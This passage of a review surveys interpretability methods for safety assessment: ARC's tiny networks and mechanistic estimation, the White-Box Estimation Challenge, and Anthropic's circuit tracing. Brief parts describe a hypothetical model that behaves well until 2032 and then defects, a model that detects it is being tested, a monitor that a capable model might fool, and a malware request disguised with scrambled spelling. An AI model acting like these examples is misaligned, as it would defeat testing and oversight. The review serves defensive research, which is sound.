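Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, borrow criteria from the philosophy of science to decide which of two explanations is better. They call these criteria explanatory virtues and define most of them mathematically. Accuracy is the probability an explanation assigns to the observations it was built on, and fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to new ones. An explanation should also make predictions that could turn out false, account for many observations together and, where possible, appeal to general laws. They offer three measures of simplicity: the number of things the explanation assumes, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that could produce it.

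They also want an explanation to be hard to vary, which means that no small change to it would raise

log(accuracy) − complexity.

The Pizza network shows why this is useful. The Clock explanation would fit this network only with dozens of added corrections, one for each difference between the two numbers. The Pizza formula fits with one extra factor, which follows from how the algorithm works.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that researchers pay too little attention to simplicity, general laws and whether an explanation connects separate observations. They consider compact proofs promising because the method takes many of the virtues into account. Jaburi helped develop the proofs for rearrangements, so this judgment is not independent, but the reasoning is sound. A proof's length measures simplicity, and the accuracy it guarantees shows how well the explanation fits. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues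 (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, likewise divide the quality of an explanation into faithfulness and complexity, aiming to let computers search for good explanations.

Like Queloz and Beckmann's compression formula, these grades give no extra weight to rare but dangerous failures. The proofs by Gross and colleagues can give them extra weight, because the method works for any exactly defined score and any mix of inputs. An assessor who cared most about lists whose two largest numbers are close together could ask for a guarantee that counts only those lists. The 95.3% figure does not provide that guarantee, since the lists not covered by the proof could include a large share of these lists.

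## Networks of 10, 32 and 432 parameters

A mechanistic estimate gives the most plausible figure, whereas a proof has to assume the worst about anything unexplained. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, hopes to use such estimates for AI failures that are too rare to find by testing, and has started with tiny networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand one with 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, they still do not fully understand one with 432.

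### Finding the second-largest number

The networks that ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. A network with *d* internal units that reads *n* numbers, *x*₀ to *x*ₙ₋₁, works as follows:

*h*₀ = 0

*h*ₜ₊₁ = ReLU(*V* *h*ₜ + *U* *x*ₜ)

scores = *W* *h*ₙ.

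Here *h* is the list of unit values, which is the network's only memory of the numbers it has received. *U* holds *d* weights for the incoming number, *V* holds *d*² weights for how the units affect one another at the next step, and *W* holds *nd* weights that turn the final unit values into a score for each position. The network picks the position with the highest score. A network with two units has 10 parameters when it takes two numbers, one with four units has 32 when it takes three, and one with 16 units has 432 when it takes ten.

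### The 10-parameter network

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. If both numbers come from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on zero), the network gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. ARC's researchers could work out this error rate from the weights.

They first rescaled the units, which changes none of the answers, so that the weights for the incoming number became +1 and −1. *V* then has the rows (−*p*, *q*) and (*r*, −*s*), where *p* and *s* lie between 0 and 1, and *q* and *r* are at least 1. *W* has the signs (+, −) and (−, +).

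Suppose *x*₀ is positive. One unit stores it and the other stores zero. After the network reads *x*₁, the two units hold

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *px*₀) and *z* = ReLU(*rx*₀ − *x*₁).

If *x*₀ is negative, they hold

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *qx*₀) and *z* = ReLU(*sx*₀ − *x*₁).

Let Δ be the score for the position of *x*₁ minus the score for the position of *x*₀. The signs in *W* mean that Δ = *Bz* − *Ay*, where *A* and *B* are positive. For a correct answer, Δ must be negative when *x*₁ is the larger number and positive when *x*₀ is. Each unit is either on or off, which divides the possible pairs into six regions. Within each region, Δ is a weighted sum.

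| *x*₀ | *x*₁ | Units on | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | above *rx*₀ | *y* | *A*(*px*₀ − *x*₁) |
| Positive | between *px*₀ and *rx*₀ | both | (*Ap* + *Br*)*x*₀ − (*A* + *B*)*x*₁ |
| Positive | below *px*₀ | *z* | *B*(*rx*₀ − *x*₁) |
| Negative | above *sx*₀ | *y* | *A*(*qx*₀ − *x*₁) |
| Negative | between *qx*₀ and *sx*₀ | both | (*Aq* + *Bs*)*x*₀ − (*A* + *B*)*x*₁ |
| Negative | below *qx*₀ | *z* | *B*(*sx*₀ − *x*₁) |

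The network is always right when only one unit is on. In the top row, for instance, *x*₁ is larger than *rx*₀ and therefore than *x*₀. Because *p* is at most 1, *x*₁ is also larger than *px*₀, so Δ is negative, as it should be.

Errors can occur only when both units are on. In those two regions the network compares the numbers correctly if the coefficients of *x*₀ and *x*₁ are equal, and ARC found that they match to within about one part in 2,048. If the coefficient of *x*₀ is too large by that much, the network gets the pair 1 and 1.0003 wrong but 1 and 1.001 right.

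The error rate follows from some geometry. Plotted on a plane, pairs of independent normal numbers are equally likely to lie in every direction from the origin. The network's boundary between its two answers and the correct boundary, *x*₀ = *x*₁, differ by an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two regions, or 1/2,048 in total. A full circle is 2π radians, so the share of wrong answers is

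1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000,

which is very close to the rate that ARC measured.

The analysis also shows how to repair the network. If *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* are all 1, the units hold ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₀) and ReLU(*x*₀ − *x*₁) whatever the sign of *x*₀. If the output weights are also equal, the network never makes a mistake.

### Two tests of an explanation

ARC treats an explanation of a network's performance as a mechanistic estimate of that performance. Such an estimate can be very crude. For example, someone who hasn't looked at any weights might estimate that a network choosing among ten positions is 10% accurate. ARC therefore has two ways to grade an estimate.

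The more practical test is whether an explanation leads to an estimate at least as accurate as sampling gives for the same amount of computing. Sampling 10,000 random lists would typically give the accuracy of the 432-parameter network to within 0.2 percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many lists. The estimate for the 10-parameter network passes easily, because it takes a handful of operations and sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to match it. An estimate for one network could be right by luck, so ARC adds random noise to the weights many times and averages the squared error over the altered networks.

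The stricter test, surprise accounting, asks how much of the network's success still looks like a coincidence. An event with probability *P* carries log₂(1/*P*) bits of surprise. If someone assumed that the 10-parameter network was guessing, 1,000 right answers in a row would be a surprise of 1,000 bits. The explanation removes nearly all of this but relies on facts about the weights that are themselves surprising:

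- the signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four entries of *V* is larger or smaller than 1 in size (14 bits)
- which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions where one unit is on (4 bits)
- the match between the coefficients to one part in 2¹¹ in each of the other two regions (22 bits).

The total is about 40 bits. Four of them look redundant, since the table shows that the comparisons in the one-unit regions follow from the sizes of *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*. The conclusion would be the same with 36 bits.

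ARC counts a network as fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Selecting one set of weights from 2⁴⁰ equally likely sets would take 40 bits. ARC thinks 40 bits is plausible here, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal to get such good results. But nobody has measured the amount of optimisation, so calling the network fully understood is partly a judgment.

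Checking each region in turn works only for very small networks. In the 432-parameter network, 16 units over ten steps allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ on-off combinations. An explanation that listed what happens in each would contain far more surprise than the weights can hold and take far longer than sampling.

### Where the method stops working

The network with 32 parameters finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. It already has too many regions for ARC to accept a full list of them as an explanation. But some of its weights are nearly mirror images of others, so the researchers could handle several regions at once. The resulting estimates are about as accurate as sampling with the same amount of compute. ARC is less sure that the estimates meet the stricter test. Still, the researchers again learned enough to build a better network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

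The 432-parameter network picks the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Here the researchers looked for features, and they found that two of the 16 units, numbered 2 and 4, depend almost entirely on each other and on the incoming number. In simplified form, the new values are

unit 2 = old unit 2 + old unit 4

unit 4 = ReLU(*x* − old unit 2 − old unit 4).

Together they keep track of the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Unit 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. Units 6, 7 and 1 use these values to calculate further maximums, each minus the latest number. The list 4, 7, 2, 5 shows what the five units do:

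| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 7 | Unit 6 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Unit 7 gives the distance from the latest number up to the overall maximum. Unit 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the latest, and unit 1 leaves out the one before that. After the network reads the 5, unit 1 leaves out the 7, and its value of 0 means 5 is the largest of the remaining numbers. Leaving out a number is useful because the second-largest number becomes the maximum when the largest is left out. ARC's researchers built a network with 22 units that calculates all ten of these "leave-one-out" maximums and reaches 99% accuracy.

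The researchers' account of the trained network is incomplete. It covers only five of the 16 units, and most of the other 11 have many more connections that matter. The researchers also have not matched most of the trained network's units to units in the hand-built one, so the trained network may use a different method for much of the task. The Clock and Pizza networks, for example, give identical answers by different algorithms. The formulas for the five units are approximations, and the researchers have not worked out how the errors affect the answers. The errors matter more for units that depend on several others.

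As a result, ARC cannot turn these features into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. Someone could describe the five units correctly, predict their values for a new list and still be unable to explain why the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than 80%. ARC would consider an estimate that matches sampling on this network a major research breakthrough. A language model can easily do the network's task and has billions of parameters.

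### The matching sampling principle

ARC believes that good mechanistic estimates exist for every network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out this belief as a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Suppose a network *M* takes a known context *c* and a random input *x*, and someone wants its average output over all *x*. The conjecture holds that for every type of network there is an estimator *G*, and for every setting of the weights an explanation no longer than roughly the weights themselves, such that *G* has these properties for any chosen error level *ε*:

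- It takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/*ε*² random inputs.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most *ε*² times the average variance of the network's output.
- It is mechanistic.

Random sampling with 1/*ε*² inputs would achieve the same error. ARC included the context because, if *G* had to answer only one question, the explanation could just be the answer.

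ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the conjecture is not a precise mathematical statement. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator may not assume without a reason that untested inputs resemble tested ones. For example, suppose the only information about a network is that its outputs should average zero, and then running it on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs gives 1 every time. A sampler would estimate an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator should estimate 100/2ⁿ, because there is no reason to expect 1 from the untested inputs.

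The argument for the conjecture is that a network's behaviour consists of structure and chance. If a circuit outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs instead of 50%, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, something about the circuit must explain it. An estimator that knows the explanation should do at least as well as one that samples inputs at random. This is an intuition, not a proof. The conjecture would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play.

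An assessor can't use an explanation that nobody can find. ARC therefore has another version of the conjecture, in which an algorithm tracks the network's training and builds the explanation in about the time the training takes.

### Networks with random weights

ARC has made the most progress with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and applies a function such as ReLU. They drew all the weights at random and, for each set of weights, estimated the network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network.

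For a single unit, this takes one line. If the input *Z* to a ReLU is standard normal, its average output is

E[ReLU(*Z*)] = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

Someone who averaged 10,000 random samples instead would typically be off by about 0.006.

In a network, the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and they are no longer exactly normal or independent. Wu and colleagues describe them with numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones measure how much each unit varies and how pairs of units vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how a distribution differs from normal. The algorithm starts with the input's cumulants and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, up to a maximum order *K*. It approximates the ReLUs with polynomials so that it can calculate the cumulants of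 their outputs. The first-order cumulants of the last layer are its estimate of the network's average output.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a network with *n* units per layer and a fixed number of layers, their best version reaches a squared error of order *ε*² in time proportional to *n*/*ε*². Sampling takes *n* times as long. The proof covers polynomial activation functions instead of ReLUs and applies only when the permitted error is small enough. With ReLUs and 256 units per layer, sampling needed about 1,000 times as many arithmetic operations as their best versions in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as many in networks with four. However, the algorithms often run more slowly than sampling because ARC has not optimised the code.

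With eight hidden layers, the versions that track fourth-order cumulants do worse than sampling. Each layer's estimates rest on those of the layer before, so the parts that the algorithm leaves out accumulate. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times

(*L*/*n*)^*K*,

where *L* is the number of hidden layers. If so, doubling the depth could multiply this limit by 16 when *K* is 4, and doubling the width as well would bring it back down. Sampling has no such problem, since its error depends on the number of samples and the variance of the output.

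### A contest between estimation and sampling

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests, opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better algorithms for random networks. According to AIcrowd, entrants submit a program that reads a network's weights and estimates the average output of each unit in the last layer. The program may use any method, including sampling, within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. Its score, where lower is better, is its squared error multiplied by the share of the budget it uses, or by one half if it uses less than half. When ARC announced the contest, it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

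The published results of Phase 1, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 units, suggest the opposite, at least for deep networks. In August, jamesrahenry (2026) used a language model to help survey the entrants' write-ups for *A Technique Census of Phase 1*. Team Puffi got one of the best documented scores, 0.91 × 10⁻⁷, by running the network on inputs spread evenly in all directions instead of random ones. The team's mechanistic estimator scored 16.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is worse than the reference score of 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ that another participant, skye_nygaard (2026), gives for plain random sampling.

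Mechanistic methods still helped when combined with sampling. Team Puffi's best entry also calculated the cumulants of the first nine layers and used them to correct the sampled answer, which reduced the error by 17.6%. Another entrant, kaileh57, proved that for an idealised, infinitely wide network, choosing a better fixed set of about 66,000 inputs can bring hardly any improvement. Further gains therefore have to come from using the particular network's weights, combining methods or reducing the compute each run needs.

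The write-ups may not represent the strongest entries. An earlier instalment of the survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, mentions a participant who found 864 submissions that outscored their own, nearly all of them undocumented. The organisers also removed two leading entries after a final rescoring, and jamesrahenry reports that no published technique could explain those entries' scores.

Phase 2 should suit mechanistic methods better. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* describes the new networks as 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, so the ratio of depth to width, *L*/*n*, falls from 1/8 to 1/64. The compute budget grew by about the same factor as the compute needed to run a network, so both phases allow roughly 65,000 runs. If the conjectured error formula holds, cumulant estimates should become much more accurate, while plain sampling should stay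 about as accurate as before.

AIcrowd set the deadline for 17 October 2026, after which it would rank each team's final entry on unseen networks. Searches found no official final ranking. A separate prize for algorithmic ideas will not show which approach is more accurate, because ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over heavy sampling.

### Failures too rare to sample

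ARC wants better estimates mainly because a failure that never appears in testing can become common when conditions change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that infers the current year from what it reads, behaves exactly as its developers want until 2032, and then does something completely different. Testers could feed it newspaper articles with false dates, but a capable model might detect inconsistent details and infer that it is being tested.

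With a good estimator, the testers could define a large family of articles with randomly chosen names and events, instead of having to produce a convincing article. A few articles in the family might happen to be convincing. The estimator might identify three units inside the model that each detect a different detail, and show that the harmful behaviour starts when all three are active. It could then calculate the probability of this combination without an example of it, and developers could train the model to reduce that probability.

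ARC illustrates the possible reduction in testing with a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three together is 10⁻¹⁸. Nobody could run 10¹⁸ tests, but about three million would be enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. If the conditions always occurred together, however, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher, so wrongly assuming independence could make a dangerous model look safe.

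Wu and colleagues tested their method on random networks with four hidden layers of width 256, estimating the probability of a rare event in which a unit's input exceeded 3. Their algorithm used about as much arithmetic as running the network 5,695 times. If that many runs never produced the event, the rule of three would only limit its probability to about one in 1,900. The algorithm estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, and it outperformed the four alternatives tested down to nearly one in 57 million.

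Results for trained networks are less encouraging. Hilton describes earlier experiments on small language models with one to four layers, where the "catastrophe" was the model predicting a particular word, such as "tree". The probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The best method based on the model's internals split each internal state into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, which produced many artificial states from a few real ones. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which tries inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for that bias.

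The newer algorithm does not yet apply to trained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, but the algorithm keeps only the low-order ones. ARC hopes that an explanation updated at each step of training could indicate which ones to keep. Until someone achieves this, assessors cannot use the method on models that people would want to deploy, because a model must be trained to do anything useful or harmful.

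An assessor would also have to define the catastrophe and the range of inputs precisely enough for a computer to use, as with the ACAS Xu properties. ARC suggests using another AI system to classify outputs as catastrophic or not, but acknowledges that a more capable model might fool that system.

### Reading weights as text

If a language model could read a network's weights and describe what the network does, an assessor might not need any of these methods. Takehi and colleagues claim that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, can do this for some small networks. They report that it named the game one network had learned to play and improved other networks by editing their weights.

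In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (November 2026), Ahmed tested the reading part of this claim with Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. He trained image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and gave Claude every weight as text, along with the layer formulas. Claude could not run code or the classifier, and Ahmed did not tell it what the pictures or categories were.

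The model was good at local arithmetic. For example, it worked out that some classifiers had stopped training after three steps. It used a stored average that starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each step, so after three steps 0.9³, or 0.729, of the starting value remains.

The model also recognised, with about 90% confidence, that two classifiers had been trained on CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small pictures of vehicles and animals. Ahmed then changed the order of one classifier's outputs without affecting how well it worked. The model still found from the weights which four outputs belong together, but it named them from memory, using the usual CIFAR-10 order. It misinterpreted all nine pairs of categories that it tried to interpret, and it mistook automobiles and trucks for deer and horses.

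The model made similar mistakes with less familiar pictures. It misidentified Japanese characters as digits from MNIST, another famous collection, and fast food as pictures from CIFAR-10. Another classifier labelled satellite pictures with 99.57% accuracy, but the model assigned 70% confidence to the claim that this classifier labelled animals, and it named the output for trees "frog".

These are mostly single runs of one model, and Ahmed scored the answers without a second person to check them. He also points out that following 125,000 weights by hand within one reply may be impossible for any reader. He did not try the more direct test of giving the model one input and asking for the classifier's exact output. His results show that a correct description is weak evidence of understanding when the network performs a well-known task. They do not refute Takehi and colleagues, who used a different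 model and sometimes let it run code. An assessor using this method should first test it on networks with reordered outputs and unfamiliar data.

### Estimates that nobody understands

An estimator could pass ARC's tests without anyone learning how the network works, and ARC does not consider this a failure. Its researchers expect large networks to contain structures too complex for people to understand fully. An explanation of such a network might be as long and as hard to read as the network itself, and its purpose would be to let an algorithm calculate the right answer. Hilton concedes that "explanation" may be a poor word for this. He prefers to judge explanations by what they make possible, because this shows why each requirement is there.

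This is a reasonable answer for some safety claims, as the ACAS Xu proofs show. A reliable estimate of the probability of a catastrophe would help an assessor more than an elegant explanation of five of the 16 units.

But the ACAS Xu results are proofs, and a mechanistic estimate comes with no guarantee for the individual network. ARC does not require the estimator to check that the explanation it receives is true. In the version of the conjecture that involves training, the error is small on average over many training runs, but it could still be large for the one model an assessor has to judge. Assessors can check the estimates against sampling for common events, but not for the rare events that make the method useful. If they also cannot read the explanation, they cannot tell if it treats three connected conditions as independent.

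The estimator also covers only the events that people have defined as catastrophes, and a low estimate for one event gives no information about others. Someone who understood how a model recognises the year might discover a danger that nobody had thought to define.

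## Language models split into features, circuits and weight components

An assessor looking for a danger that nobody has defined yet needs to divide a language model into parts that people can describe. The most obvious parts are the model's neurons, which are simple units like ReLUs, and the heads that make up each attention layer.

Single neurons, like the transistors of the 6502, are poor units for explaining how a system works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that some neurons, in both artificial networks and brains, respond to several unrelated things, and that attention heads have the same problem. One likely reason is superposition, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many of them.

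A model could, for example, store three concepts in two neurons:

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Contracts | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Chemistry | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, so no single label fits it. The two neurons' values together still identify the concept, as long as only one concept occurs at a time. If the two values are plotted as a point on a plane, each concept has its own direction from the origin. Researchers call such a direction a feature if it corresponds to something people can describe. A circuit is a set of connected features that carries out a task.

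### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to find these directions. They first record the model's internal activity at one point, a list of numbers *x*, for a great many pieces of text. The autoencoder converts *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from them:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

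*x̂* = *W*d*f* + *b*d.

Each column of *W*d is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training adjusts both tables of weights and both lists of constants to minimise the loss

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first term is the squared distance between the real activity and the rebuilt version, so it penalises the autoencoder for leaving things out. The second term adds up the feature strengths, which favours describing each text with a few features rather than many. The number *λ* sets the balance between the two. Developers also fix the length of each column of *W*d. Otherwise, training could lower the second term by shrinking every strength and lengthening the columns to compensate.

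In the example with two neurons, a text about cats produces the activity (1, 0). If *λ* is 0.1 and the autoencoder uses the cat feature at strength 1, the rebuilt activity matches the original exactly and the loss is 0.1. At strength 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05² + 0.095 = 0.0975. The penalty therefore makes the autoencoder set a feature's strength too low, even when the feature's direction is exactly right.

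Researchers label each feature after extracting it, mainly by reading the texts in which it is strongest, rather than choosing the concepts in advance. By mid-2024, they could extract features from models with billions of parameters (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Anthropic announced that it had identified how Claude Sonnet, one of its deployed models, represents millions of concepts. But a list of concepts does not show how the model uses them to produce an answer.

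### Building a replacement model

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a method for tracing the steps between a prompt and an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates what the model's neurons do instead of rebuilding the activity at one point. Each of its features takes its input from one layer and contributes to the imitated output of that layer and all later ones. If *y*ₗ is the real output of the neurons in layer *l* and *ŷ*ₗ is the imitation, the loss is

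*L* = Σₗ ‖*ŷ*ₗ − *y*ₗ‖² + *λ* Σᵢ tanh(*c* ‖*w*ᵢ‖ *a*ᵢ).

Here *a*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, ‖*w*ᵢ‖ is the size of the weights through which it contributes, and *c* is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, making a strong feature stronger barely increases the penalty. This penalty therefore comes closer to counting the active features than the autoencoder's penalty does.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features. On average, about 235 of them are active for each token (a word or part of a word). The researchers swap the model's neurons for these features and call the result a replacement model.

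The replacement is a rough copy. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because Ameisen and colleagues had removed prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80% confident.

To study a single prompt, researchers add error terms to the replacement model, equal to the difference between its outputs and the original model's at every layer and position. They also hold its attention pattern, which records how much each position draws on the others, fixed to the original model's pattern. With these corrections, the replacement model gives exactly the original's output for that prompt.

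The researchers can then calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. If feature *s* has strength *a*ₛ and the connection from *s* to *t* has weight *w*ₛₜ, the contribution is

*A*ₛₜ = *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ.

The total input to feature *t* is the sum of all such contributions, including those from the error terms and the words of the prompt. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, from the prompt to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program keeps only the most influential ones. The smaller graph typically has about a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

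### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers labelled the active features and grouped those with similar roles. In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then activate features for saying "Austin". The graph contains both this two-step route and a shortcut, and the model seems to use both.

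This graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activity inside Haiku itself. To suppress a group of features, they set its activity to a negative multiple of its normal strength rather than to zero.

| Change to Haiku | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" features | The features for naming a capital weaken, but the Texas features hardly change |
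| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers had found the California features by analysing the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The swap is strong evidence that Haiku can use the identity of a state to find its capital, but it does not measure how much of the original answer came from this route rather than the shortcut.

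Some of the other results are weaker evidence than they look, because the method holds the changed features fixed over a range of layers. Within that range, the effects have to match the direct effects in the graph, so only later features and the final answer can contradict the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the answer as the most important test. The same caution applied to the networks that combine rearrangements, where interventions appeared to support an account that could not be true.

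### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from those successes, and they say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues found that the largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the largest one for the 18-layer model. They also scored how much of a graph consists of features instead of error terms. In one example from the 18-layer model, features and words accounted for 80% of the input to the important nodes, but they could trace only 61% of the influence on the answer all the way back to the prompt. Any path that reaches an error term stops there, because error terms have no inputs in the graph.

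They then checked whether changing the replacement model has the same effects as making the equivalent change to the original. One layer after the change, the directions of the two effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so an account of a few neighbouring steps is more reliable than one of a long chain.

A graph can also be simpler than the model's computation. On a prompt asking for the country that goes with Copenhagen, a version of the method with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path through seven successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced them with features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it hides a process in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other from layer to layer. If the original model works that way too, the simpler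 graph is unfaithful.

The method fails on some prompts because it does not explain attention. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph attributes the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. The model probably did so because the earlier "Sally" also followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows the model copying the letter next to 1945 but not how it identified 1945 as the right answer. A follow-up paper, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), adds explanations of attention to the graphs.

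For a safety assessment, the error terms may be a bigger problem. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, Haiku refused it, but nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error terms, so nobody could trace what triggered the refusal. The transcoder learns from ordinary text and is likely to do worst on strange inputs, which are often the ones attackers use.

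The graphs also show only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature that stayed inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for familiar people and facts. If Haiku invents an answer about an unfamiliar person, the assessor needs to find out why the "can't answer" features were off. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". Someone who didn't already suspect such a mechanism would have had to search millions of inactive features.

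Other methods translate internal activity into words. Barez and colleagues survey several, including the logit lens, which traces how a model's prediction develops from layer to layer, and LatentQA, which trains a language model to describe internal activity. These descriptions are easier to read than a graph with hundreds of nodes, but they need the same tests. Ahmed's experiment with classifier weights showed that a language model can give a fluent, confident description that is wrong.

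### Features that split, merge or change

A transcoder or autoencoder with more features usually reconstructs the model's activity better, but its features also tend to become narrower, which researchers call feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features were less general in larger transcoders.

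A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. The general feature might then represent "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". The autoencoder's loss function encourages this. Suppose the activity for New York is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for American cities and one for New York. Two separate features would each have strength 1, for a total penalty of 2*λ*. A single feature pointing halfway between them would reconstruct the same activity at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41*λ*. Training therefore favours the single feature, and the general one stays off for New York. An assessor who monitors a feature for dangerous chemicals could similarly miss a well-known poison that has its own feature.

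Barez and colleagues also list instability across seeds among the failures of sparse autoencoders. A seed determines the random numbers that training starts from, and a different seed can produce different features from the same model and data. This can happen when several sets of features fit equally well. If a model represents the time of day as a position on a circle, 12 evenly spaced features could cover it. One autoencoder might centre its features on one o'clock, two o'clock and so on, while another centres them on the half hours. Neither set is wrong, but an assessor should not conclude that the model has exactly 12 categories of time.

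Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand to deal with splitting, as in the Dallas example. They acknowledge that this takes a lot of work and probably loses information. They also suggest methods that arrange features in a hierarchy, so that a general feature can exist alongside specific ones.

A better defence is that an intervention can confirm a mechanism even if the features are not unique. Swapping Texas for California changed Haiku's answer, even if another transcoder would have divided the activity differently. This defence works for mechanisms that researchers find, but it helps little when an assessor searches for a dangerous mechanism and finds nothing, because the mechanism may be split among many features, absorbed into others or hidden in the error terms.

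### Accounts that hold for one prompt

Each attribution graph uses the attention pattern and error terms of a single prompt, so strictly it explains only that prompt. The graph for Oakland had the same structure as the one for Dallas, which suggests the mechanism is more general. But an assessor can't draw a graph for every prompt a safety claim covers.

The transcoder also has weights between features that are the same for every prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues tried to read general mechanisms from these weights. They found that many of the largest ones connect unrelated features. Such a weight has no effect if the two features are never active together. The researchers can filter out these connections using how often features are active together, but this also removes real ones in which one feature switches another off.

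The researchers had more success with a narrow task. They gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked only at the features active on these prompts. Most of the connections made sense. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimates the approximate size of the answer. Another detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and activates features for sums ending in 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku's answer changed from 95 to 98. The final digit was wrong, but the size was about right, as the explanation implies.

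Ameisen and colleagues could also check their labels for addition features, because they could plot each feature's response to every possible sum. They found many mistakes. For instance, judging from ordinary text, they had labeled a feature for "6 plus 9" as a feature for any sum ending in 5. They expect labels to be less reliable for vaguer subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal, where nobody can plot every case.

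### Training a model with most weights set to zero

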